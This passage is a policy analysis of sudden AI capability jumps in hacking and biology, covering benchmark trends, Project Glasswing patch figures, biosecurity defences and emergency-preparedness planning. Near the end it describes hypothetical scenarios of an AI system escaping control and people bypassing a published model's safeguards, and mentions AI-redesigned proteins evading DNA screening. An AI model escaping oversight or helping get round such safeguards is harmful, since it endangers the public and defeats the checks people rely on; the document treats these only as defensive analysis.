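Scoring methods don't fully explain the jump in cyber performance in 2026. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some of the tests behind Mythos's lead give partial credit, so at least part of the jump reflects a change in the model. ExploitBench, for example, awards up to 16 points for how much control a model gains over a browser's JavaScript engine, and the index counts the average number of steps completed on the AISI ranges.

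The advance was also narrower than a general jump in hacking ability. Epoch AI finds clear evidence of a jump in exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack, but much weaker evidence of one in finding flaws. In May, 21 organisations reported 262 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 average, but some of the increase may have come from more searching, because Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws. In curl, heavily checked software that several AI scanners had already examined, Mythos found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

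Schaeffer and colleagues' argument helps forecasters, who can look for steady progress on a task even while every model fails the test. It is less reassuring for network owners, because the harm from an attack does depend on all-or-nothing success. An attacker who has to get through ten defences steals nothing until the last one fails, and can then take everything.

### An even trend and an uneven skill

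General ability has risen much more evenly. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks from many subjects, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI did find an earlier break in the general trend, in April 2024, after which the best score rose about 90 per cent faster than before.

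2026 hardly stands out as an unusual year in Epoch AI's index, even though models went from never finishing The Last Ones to solving Zero Energy every time. One reason is that a broad index dilutes a change in any single skill. If an index averaged 50 skills, and one rose by 20 points while the rest rose by one, the average would rise by 1.38 points instead of 1. Epoch AI's index isn't a simple average, but a leap in one skill would be hard to see in it for the same reason.

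Steady general improvement can also cause a sudden leap in a dangerous skill. According to The Decoder, AISI regards the recent gains in hacking as a by-product of broader progress in autonomy, reasoning and programming. A model that gets slightly better at planning, writing code and noticing its own mistakes becomes slightly more reliable at every step of an attack. Over 32 steps, these small gains compound into a much higher chance of completing the whole attack. If AISI is right, a dangerous skill can appear without any developer aiming for it and without any break in the general trend.

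AISI's other measure of hacking skill has moved less smoothly than the general index. This measure is how long a task can take a human expert before a model's success rate falls below 80 per cent. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI says it is unclear whether these results are an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

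The two estimates give very different forecasts. Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. Even the faster trend is smooth, but it wouldn't feel smooth to an organisation that reviews its security once a year. AISI put the task length for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, that would rise to about an hour and a half after one year and more than nine hours after two.

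AISI can't easily measure what came next because it has few tasks hard enough for the newest models. Only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the figure. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's measurements of software engineering, a related but broader skill, so the evidence for a fast trend doesn't depend on one set of hacking tasks. It is much less certain whether the trend has sped up again.

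### How well observers foresaw 2026

AISI had good reasons to expect rapid progress but still underestimated it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy cybersecurity range. The range was solved the first time AISI used it, and GPT-6 Astra had been on the market since September. AISI had raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, but progress exceeded even the revised ones, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian report.

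OpenAI announced its own results for Astra in August and September. They made a strong result in AISI's tests much less surprising, although they didn't show how the model would do on a network that OpenAI had not built. Outsiders who read them in September had three months' more warning than those who waited for AISI's results on 1 December.

Forecasters' errors in both cyber and biology were mainly about timing. In biology, most expected AI to match top virologists on a written test years later than it did. Such errors can badly damage a plan. A water company that needs 24 months to build a defence might expect the ability to reach frontier AI in 12 months and attackers four months after that, which would leave it unprotected for eight months. If the ability reaches the frontier in four months instead and the lag stays the same, the company is unprotected for 16 months.

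It is still unclear whether the Zero Energy result reflects a break in the trend or steady progress crossing a threshold. AISI saw models doing original security research, which was new and suggests a real change in what they can do. But the number of solved runs doesn't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to succeeding. Observers could have seen Astra's success coming if Sol had recovered most of what it needed and failed near the end, but probably not if it had got nowhere. AISI could help to settle this by scoring partial progress on its next range.

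For most attackers, the important jump in capability is still to come, because OpenAI keeps Astra behind safeguards. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects open models with comparable hacking skills during 2027. That forecast depends on the lag between frontier and open models, which AISI has measured several times, so it is probably more reliable than a forecast of what the next frontier model will be able to do.

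## Whether defences can be built in time

If Haigh's forecast is right, some time in 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that hacks about as well as Astra. Whether defenders can be ready by then depends on how quickly they can repair or replace weak systems. Biological defences differ because many of them have to exist before an attack.

### What the offence–defence balance depends on

The offence–defence balance describes whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. A model that finds software flaws could favour either side, because attacks and repairs both begin with finding a flaw. Which side gains depends on who gets the model first, how quickly the software's owner can fix a flaw, and how many systems never get the fix.

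Systems that never get a security fix are easy to underrate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 hospitals use the same program, and its maker publishes a fix for a serious flaw. Eighty hospitals install it after 14 days, 15 after 180 days, and five never do. Attackers study the fix to learn how to exploit the flaw. Each hospital is exposed from the day a working attack exists until it installs the fix.

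| Situation | Exposed hospital-days in the first year |
|---|---|
| Attackers need 60 days to build an attack | 3,325 |
| Attackers need 2 days | 5,445 |
| Attackers need 2 days, but the 80 prompt hospitals install the fix within one | 4,485 |
| Attackers need 2 days, but the 15 slow hospitals install the fix after 14 | 2,955 |
| Attackers need 2 days, but the last five hospitals disconnect the program by then | 3,630 |

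Faster attackers raise the exposure by almost two-thirds. The hospitals that already act promptly can remove less than a fifth of the exposure by acting even faster, because most of it comes from the other 20 hospitals.

*National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), a doctrine for Estonia's cyber defence, reports that the time between a flaw becoming public and someone exploiting it has fallen from months to days, and sometimes to hours.

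Biology seems to favour attackers. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* describes a RAND analysis that reached this conclusion and found only one advantage for defenders: they have more money, better facilities and open access to science, while attackers have to work in secret. Cheaper biotechnology could erode this advantage.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software access to its model Mythos Preview. The aim was to get a dangerous capability to defenders first. According to Anthropic, the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

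Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says most partners each found hundreds of serious flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Mozilla is close to the best case for defence because it can send updates straight to its users.

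Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, was much harder to fix. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and published the status of the serious flaws as of 22 May.

| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security researchers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
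| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reports include some that nobody had checked first, because some maintainers asked to see the findings directly. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

Most of the reports were still recent, and Anthropic expected many more patches to follow. The industry usually publishes a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities reported by that date.

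About three months later, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger. The company had found 26,153 possible flaws, but less than a tenth had reached a maintainer. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Even the higher number is about a quarter of the 1,596 flaws that maintainers had known about since May or earlier. At the same pace, maintainers would need more than four years to clear the reports already waiting if the ledger is right, or just under two if the dashboard is.

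These figures may make the situation look worse than it was. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many findings were less serious than Anthropic's model, Claude, had rated them. Where both had given a rating, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws as serious and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, but his criticism rests on Anthropic's published numbers. The security expert Bruce Schneier also found the data suspicious, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* he objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. The company has a good reason to withhold them until users have installed the patches, but withholding them stops outsiders from checking its claims.

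How quickly a flaw is patched may depend more on who owns the code than on which model finds the flaw. Anthropic says companies used Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were mostly fixing their own code, so they didn't have to persuade a volunteer to fix it. The comparison is rough because Anthropic doesn't say how serious those flaws were.

In June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed. Help was most needed there, but a better model can't do all of this work, because someone still has to decide whether a patch will break the other software that depends on it.

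### Wider access for defenders

OpenAI chose to reach many more defenders. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Glasswing began, announced that the company's vetted-access programme would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. Two weeks later OpenAI opened the programme to every level of American government. In *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* (Gold, 2026), Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, said that defensive help should not go only to the "Fortune 50". Anthropic replied, in effect, that a slower approach was safer.

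Each company had a point. Wider access gets the tools to more people who need them, but it also creates more accounts that could be misused. If one vetted account in 1,000 were misused each year, there would be one case every 20 years on average with 50 accounts, and five a year with 5,000. OpenAI can close a misused account, so the harm depends on how much someone can do before the company notices.

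In August OpenAI began offering its models through security firms, whose products many organisations already use. On 3 September it committed $1 billion to a programme for water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments, community banks and charities. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* states that the sum covers subsidised access, training and technical support, so how much help it buys depends partly on what OpenAI charges for its own models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

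The published results are good but come from skilled users. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the European Union's cyber agency used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions rely on, and that fixes exist for all four. Poland's national response team found six flaws in a widely used type of router, and the maker released fixes. In a wider European review of 27 software projects with several companies' models, maintainers confirmed 95 per cent of the 88 suspected flaws they assessed. National agencies employ people who can test a model's findings on real equipment, but school districts usually don't, so they can't expect the same results from the same model.

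### Who remained exposed

OpenAI plans to reach hospitals, schools and water utilities through intermediaries, including outside security firms, according to TechInformed. That will help where such a firm already looks after the systems, but not much where nobody knows what equipment is connected to the internet or where the manufacturer stopped issuing fixes years ago.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that small organisations used to be partly protected because skilled attackers were too scarce to waste on minor targets, and that AI agents remove this protection. Suppose an attack designed for one clinic has a 1 per cent chance of earning $20,000, or $200 on average. Nobody would spend $5,000 of an expert's time on it, but it becomes profitable if an agent can do it for $50. Zhuo and colleagues have criminals in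 mind, and most such attacks would be far from catastrophic. But a criminal who breaks into thousands of neglected systems could sell the access to someone who wants to do much more damage.

In June the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that models capable of serious hacking were months away from broad availability. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* lists hospitals, water and power utilities, community banks and ports among the most exposed targets. It also describes an American executive order from the same month. The order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and sets up a clearing house to coordinate how flaws are patched. It is also meant to get defensive AI to rural hospitals and local utilities.

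In late November, an AI-assisted attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. TRT Haber reports that on the fifth day, millions of people who receive benefits still couldn't use many of its online services. The government hasn't said who was responsible. The attack shows how much the harm from an attack depends on how quickly services recover, since an hour's interruption would have mattered far less to people waiting for money.

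OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, calls the present a "defender's window", a chance to act before such attacks become common, while defenders have the best AI tools and most attackers don't. OpenAI wants governments to require AI developers, the firms that run models and their users to secure their own systems, and to invest in stronger defences. OpenAI sells the tools that defenders would buy, and the argument also gives it a reason to offer powerful hacking models to more customers. The window is real, because open-weight models lag behind closed ones by a few months. But that is little time to fix insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance, which OpenAI admits have persisted for decades.

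The advice that Britain's NCSC gave in December would help even an organisation with no AI tools. According to Help Net Security, Haigh told organisations to:

- disconnect anything that doesn't need the internet, and keep a record of what remains connected and who owns it
- install fixes within hours of their release
- watch continuously for intruders, and plan how to isolate and restore systems
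- replace or disconnect internet-facing equipment that nobody can scan, patch or monitor
- protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and rehearse an attack.

He also said that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. Infosecurity Magazine quotes him admitting that only the urgency is new.

In the invented hospital example, disconnecting the five unpatched systems reduces exposure by a third, nearly twice as much as speeding up patching at the 80 prompt hospitals. But this may be the hardest advice to follow, because a hospital that unplugs an old scanner may have to delay treatment, and a small council may have nobody who knows what the old machine does.

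Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, thinks organisations should get these basics right before they buy AI tools. In *Spy agencies say AI can help combat AI cyber risks*, Murray compares buying the tools first to putting a robot guard dog in front of an unlocked door. Larger projects can't arrive in time for the next open model. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* describes a British plan for AI agents that would spot attacks on energy, water and health services. Smaller efforts have moved faster. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two British pilot schemes have already used AI to help find and fix over 1,000 flaws in government systems.

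### Biological defences, from the order to the outbreak

RAND's August 2026 strategy is about pandemics at least ten times as severe as Covid-19, which caused about seven million confirmed deaths. It recommends nine measures that act at different points on the way to an attack. Steph Guerra, its lead author, says in an interview with RAND (2026) that no single measure is reliable enough, because an attacker may find a way round it. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that the strategy calls the risk manageable if governments, scientists, health services and technology companies build the right safeguards.

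Guerra distinguishes three ways AI could help an attacker: making a known weapon easier to obtain, helping them get round controls on materials, and designing a pathogen that doesn't exist in nature. The difference matters for defence because screening orders against a list of dangerous sequences can stop an order for a known virus but may miss a new one, whereas a respirator works against any airborne virus.

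The lead times below are rough judgements based on past programmes.

| Defence | What it does | Realistic lead time | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Stops an attacker from buying genetic material | Months for a company, a year or more for binding rules | New American rules on orders; voluntary guidance in Britain since 2024; the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 |
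| Surveillance | Detects an outbreak early | Months to extend an existing network, years to build one that finds unknown pathogens | International Health Regulations require countries to report possible international emergencies to the World Health Organization (WHO); the United States left the WHO in January 2026 |
| Protective equipment | Keeps essential workers from catching the disease | Months to fill a stockpile while factories have spare capacity | American law provides for a national stockpile, but its size depends on budgets |
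| Cleaner indoor air | Removes or kills airborne pathogens | Weeks for portable filters, years to refit buildings | ASHRAE, an engineering society, published a standard in 2023, which is voluntary unless a government adopts it |
| Vaccines and treatments | Prevent infection or make it less deadly | Most of a year at the speed of Covid-19 | Regulators can authorise them early in an emergency; the G7's target of 100 days is not binding |

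DNA screening is the only one of these defences that can stop an attack before anyone is infected. A company that makes synthetic DNA compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks that the customer is a real person with a legitimate reason to buy. But some companies don't screen, each company sees only its own orders, and laboratories can buy machines to make short pieces of DNA themselves.

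Two tests found different weaknesses in screening. In 2023 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. That test mainly measured how well companies screened for a known danger. Microsoft researchers tested the screening software by using AI to redesign harmful proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the researchers got past the safeguards and then fixed them. The team reported in *Science* that the updated software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so the test couldn't show how many would have been dangerous. A redesigned toxin is also very different from a contagious virus.

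The bioengineer Drew Endy doubts that the fix will be enough. He and his colleagues ask whether it is easier to use AI to design a new harmful molecule or to recognise one. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* likewise argues that fixed lists will be inadequate once novel organisms become easy to design, though it says the best AI systems are still well short of that. One possible answer is to look at how a customer arrived at a design. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) recommends checking the design software's records before a company makes the DNA.

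If an attacker gets past screening, the next chance to limit the harm is to detect the outbreak early. Health agencies can test patients, sewage and air travellers. Ordinary tests look for particular diseases, so a new pathogen may go unnoticed until many people are ill. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can reveal something unfamiliar, but few places do it routinely. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak 20 days earlier means catching it at one thirty-second of the size. But early detection only helps if officials act on it, and they may hesitate to lock down a city on the strength of an unusual sewage sample.

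Respirators can protect nurses, power workers and food suppliers before anyone has identified the pathogen. They have to be stockpiled in advance, because every country tries to buy them once a pandemic starts. At the beginning of Covid-19, the American stockpile held about 12 million medical respirators, while officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion masks in a year. Reusable respirators would make a smaller stockpile last longer, though workers need to know how to fit and clean them.

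Cleaner indoor air protects people who forget or refuse to wear a mask. Ventilation and filters remove pathogens, and ultraviolet light can kill them. These measures also reduce ordinary infections, so a school that installs them benefits even if no attack comes. They do little against diseases that spread by touch or through food, and they are less effective against pathogens caught from someone standing close by than against those that linger in a room's air.

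Vaccines come last because developers must first identify the pathogen. The first authorisation of a tested Covid-19 vaccine came 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, a record for speed. Researchers had studied related viruses for years, and an engineered pathogen might be less familiar. In 2021 the G7 countries set a target of 100 days, but in August 2025 the American health department began cancelling 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, which are among the fastest to design. Existing antiviral drugs can help sooner if they work against the new virus.

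Even a vaccine in 100 days would come too late if nothing else slowed the disease. An outbreak that doubles every four days can grow from one infected person to 33 million in that time. If respirators, cleaner air and changes in behaviour slowed the doubling to every ten days, it would reach about 1,000. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or stay at home, but the difference is large enough that a fast vaccine programme still needs these other measures.

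### Weeks for software and years for biology

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, think a few weeks of early access to Mythos may have been enough for defenders of important software. They contrast this with biology, where vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure take much longer, so governments would have to act before the dangerous model exists.

The claim about software fits Mozilla but not much of what followed. Three months after Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source projects, most apparently remained unfixed. Fixes also help only the people who install them. Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* reports that British firms are most at risk because they fail to keep their systems up to date or to use basic protections. A few weeks may be long enough to write a patch for a well-run product,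 but not to install it on every machine in every hospital. Leicht and Phillips-Robins acknowledge that the response to Mythos depends on defenders patching quickly.

A longer head start would help only some of those left behind. It would give a maintainer with too many reports time to work through them, but a hospital that never installs fixes would be no safer even after three years. The hospital needs someone to replace the equipment, disconnect it, or keep patients safe when it fails, and all of this work can start before the next model appears.

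Their claim about biology is stronger, but it applies to some defences more than others. A company that makes DNA can install screening software and start checking its customers within months. The Microsoft team's fix was a software update. Portable air filters can reach a school within weeks if they are in stock. A government that started late could still put these measures in place while an attacker was learning the laboratory work, although screening would not stop the attacker from using DNA they had already bought.

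Politics has been the slow part of introducing screening. President Biden ordered a screening framework in October 2023, and his officials published one the following April. It applied only to buyers with federal funding, who had until April 2025 to comply. In May 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed that deadline. The American rules now in force came years after the first order, although much of the software already existed.

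## Whether preparing for sudden jumps is prudent under either view

A government that starts preparing only after a dangerous model appears will probably be as slow as the American government was with DNA screening. Whether it should start earlier depends on how likely a disaster is, how much of the damage early preparation would prevent, and how much that preparation would cost.

### The argument and its premises

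The case for preparing has four premises:

1. A jump in usable dangerous ability is possible.
2. Some defences take longer to build than a jump would allow.
3. Some preparations help whether capabilities or safeguards matter more.
4. Those preparations cost little compared with the loss they can be expected to prevent.

If all four are true, governments and companies should prepare now, before anyone has settled which view of the risk is right.

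The results on AISI's hardest cyber range make it hard to deny that a sudden jump is possible. But nobody can prepare for every possible disaster, so the possibility gives little reason to prepare without an estimate of how likely a jump is.

Vaccines and respirator stockpiles take a long time to prepare, but not every defence does. A developer can tighten the filters on a closed model within a day, so it loses little by waiting for evidence. The argument for preparing early therefore applies only to slow defences and to anything that makes them faster, such as a standing contract with a factory.

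Setting up a channel for developers' staff to warn officials is a preparation that helps on every view. People who stress capabilities want officials to know when a model has crossed a threshold, those who stress safeguards want them to know about jailbreaks, and those who stress resilience want hospitals and power companies to be warned early. Other preparations help on only one view. Paying people to report jailbreaks, for example, does nothing about an open-weight model whose refusals anyone can remove.

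The claim about cost is the one that people are most likely to dispute, and it is easier to test with numbers.

### When a preparation is worth its cost

A preparation is worth paying for if

q × r × L + b > c

where q is the yearly chance of the disaster, r is the share of the loss that the preparation would prevent, L is the loss, b is the yearly benefit even if no disaster happens, and c is the yearly cost.

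Suppose the disaster would cost $1 trillion. The two values of q below come from the experts' estimates of epidemic risk with and without dangerous AI help, and the other numbers are invented.

| Who is estimating | q | r | Expected loss prevented each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who thinks capable models make the risk high and attackers will get round most defences | 1.25% | 0.2 | $2.5 billion |
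| Someone who thinks safeguards keep the risk low and a prepared response would contain most failures | 0.3% | 0.7 | $2.1 billion |
| Someone who thinks the risk is low and preparation hardly works | 0.3% | 0.02 | $60 million |

The first two people disagree about almost everything, yet both should support a programme that costs $1 billion a year. The third should reject it unless it brings at least $940 million a year in other benefits. The two camps will therefore often agree, but not always, and their agreement depends as much on whether preparation works as on how dangerous the models are.

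The disagreement matters again for more expensive measures. Suppose a licensing system cost $5 billion a year in lost products and research, and had no benefits apart from preventing the disaster. At a yearly risk of 1.25 per cent, it would have to prevent at least 40 per cent of the loss to be worthwhile. At 0.3 per cent, it would not be worthwhile even if it prevented the whole loss, because that would save only $3 billion a year on average.

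The benefits of different preparations also can't be added together. If two measures work independently and each would prevent half of the loss alone, the second prevents only half of what remains after the first. At a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent, the first measure is worth $1.5 billion a year and the second $750 million. A government that valued each measure separately would spend too much.

The formula can also show when to start. Suppose a defence takes two years to build, and there is a one in five chance that a jump will come in a year and raise the yearly risk to 1.25 per cent. Starting now, instead of on the day of the jump, would make the defence ready a year sooner. If it prevents a fifth of the loss, that extra year of protection is worth $2.5 billion if the jump comes, or $500 million on average. Starting now therefore makes sense if the early work costs less than $500 million,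 even if all of it would be wasted without a jump. If the chance of a jump were one in 50, the early start would be worth only $50 million.

A programme that passes this test still may not be justified, because the same money might prevent more harm elsewhere. On the other hand, the formula treats a small chance of losing $1 trillion as no worse than a certain loss equal to the expected loss. People who buy insurance usually pay more than their expected loss, and a government might reasonably do the same to avoid a disaster it could not recover from.

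### Whether anyone knows the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they say a probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophes have neither, so the estimates are personal judgements, which often differ by a factor of ten or more. The effects of policies are just as uncertain, since a restriction meant to reduce the risk might increase it. They want governments to prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

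The AI Futures Project replies that people prepare for nuclear war with numbers no better than these, and argues that being very unsure about a danger does not justify acting as if one were certain to be safe. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter at 40 per cent or more. The project also recalls early March 2020, when some commentators thought it too speculative to expect a global pandemic because nobody had shown that the virus would spread outside China as it had in Wuhan.

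Each side is right about some preparations. If a preparation's everyday benefits exceed its cost (b > c), nobody needs to estimate q, the chance of a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule selects such measures. But a stockpile of respirators that may sit unused for decades can't pass that test, so someone has to judge whether a pandemic is likely enough to justify it. A government that declines to estimate q and buys no respirators has still, in effect, decided that the risk is too small to justify buying them.

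The judgement can be made less arbitrary. Some AI disasters have never been imagined, so analysts can't give them a probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The proposal is modelled on American terrorism insurance. In 2024 officials asked insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta, and specified the street corner, wind speed and wind direction.

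Carpenter and colleagues want the two teams to stay independent. They expect the exercise to restrain panic as well as complacency, because it requires turning a vague fear into a chain of events that someone can check. The method should work better for L than for q, because an insurer can count the buildings in a contaminated area but has no record of how often someone uses AI to attack a city. It could also help with r if the scenarios included what each defence would have changed.

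### Preparations that survive disagreement

A preparation is easiest to agree on when it has everyday uses, costs little, and can be undone if it proves unnecessary.

| Preparation | Value if no jump comes | What supporters have to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and reporting | Officials learn about ordinary accidents and crime | That someone will act on the reports |
| Emergency plans and exercises | Agencies work together better in other crises | That the next crisis will resemble the rehearsed ones in some respects |
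| Evaluation capacity, meaning people and equipment for testing models | Better evidence for every other decision about AI | That tests reveal something about real danger |
| Measures useful without AI, such as backups and cleaner indoor air | Fewer outages and ordinary infections | Very little about AI |
| Licences to develop or release models | Some evidence about new models | That the risk is high and officials can tell safe models from dangerous ones |
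| Bans on publishing weights | Little | That the danger is large, and that other countries won't publish equally capable models |

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction. They call policies "no regret" if they expect them to help however AI develops, and licences and bans don't qualify. They add that a government should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That loss of freedom is hard to include in c at all.

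Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, tried to find out whether the best preparations depend on a government's attitude to risk. They planned to rate 65 actions a government might need to take in 28 AI crises, including biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control. For each action in each crisis, the rater asks whether the action is relevant, whether officials could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how much it would help and what harm it might do to others. Different decision rules then rank the actions differently. For example, one rule counts every action that helps without serious side effects, while another counts only those with no substitute in the worst cases.

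Mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only actions able to change the course of the crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a model already in use qualified in 32 per cent. Coordination is useful in many crises but rarely decisive, so a government that prepared only these two actions could be well organised and still unable to stop a crisis.

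These rankings are at most a demonstration, because the team did the rating itself and rated only 13 of the 65 actions, each at most twice. But two of its recommendations cost almost nothing, and governments would be unlikely to regret following them. A government can name the agency that would lead in each kind of AI crisis, and check whether that agency knows whom to call at the AI companies and in allied countries. Mengesha and colleagues cite a Chatham House study which found that in the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19, officials built these networks of contacts only after the crisis had begun.

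### AI emergency preparedness

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines emergency preparedness as the ability to detect and prepare for urgent national security threats from AI. It tests the US government's readiness against three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system escapes control, a foreign power steals a powerful model, and people bypass the safeguards of a published model to make biological weapons.

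In the biological scenario, a company's own tests show that its model has dangerous abilities. Engineers add safeguards, but some scientists warn that a later technique could defeat them. The executives side with the less worried scientists and publish the weights. Within months somebody finds a cheap way round the safeguards. The model then helps people choose pathogens that DNA screening is unlikely to recognise, and by then the government has few options left.

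Wasil and colleagues divide preparation into detection, escalation and response, and find gaps in each. A developer's staff would be the first to know about a dangerous ability, but the rules at the time did not require the developer to tell anyone if it noticed the ability outside a formal safety test. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to warn. A senior official might not see why it mattered, or might have no plan to follow.

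Their ten recommendations follow from these gaps. To detect threats, officials would regularly interview developers' employees, run a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and place inspectors inside companies, as regulators do at nuclear plants. A dedicated unit would forecast dangerous abilities and pass warnings to senior officials. Agencies would write plans with clear triggers and assigned roles, then rehearse them. Most of these measures belong in the cheap half of the table. Placing inspectors inside companies is more intrusive, and protecting model weights, another of the recommendations, could be expensive.

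American agencies have since taken up parts of this agenda. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that three agencies issued ten practices for AI incidents and linked them to a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The practices were published on 16 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies tell developers to hold drills, score the severity of incidents, use independent auditors and build ways to shut an agent down quickly.

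The practices are voluntary and deal with agents that act without instruction. If an attacker tricks an agent into doing harm, the agencies count the action as instructed, so most deliberate misuse falls outside the definition. Being able to shut an agent down quickly would still help against a criminal directing it, but the guidance doesn't cover how a health agency should respond if someone uses a chatbot to plan an epidemic.

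State laws go a little further. California has required developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such a duty assumes whoever receives the report can work out what happened and contain it. Reporting won't protect anyone if the office that receives the reports has no experts and no powers to act.

Britain tests its emergency services more systematically. In 2026 it assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and, for the first time, had a separate team challenge the results. But its risk register classifies AI as a long-running influence on other risks, not as a possible sudden emergency, and the assessment behind the register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. Pandemic influenza topped the register from 2008 to 2020, yet the plans failed to anticipate that people without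 symptoms would spread Covid-19, which shows why preparations need to work in more than the likeliest scenario.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area for monitoring and prevention. Chinese emergency law already divides emergency work into prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery, and a standards committee has adopted the same phases for AI. Listing AI security makes it clearer who should act in an emergency, but it doesn't show that anyone has practised responding to one.

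*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes practice for emergencies in its comparison of countries. Its criteria include an emergency plan that covers AI, explicit arrangements between agencies, exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, and experience of real incidents. These criteria are sensible, but a country could meet them all with exercises about rogue agents and still have no plan for an AI-assisted epidemic.

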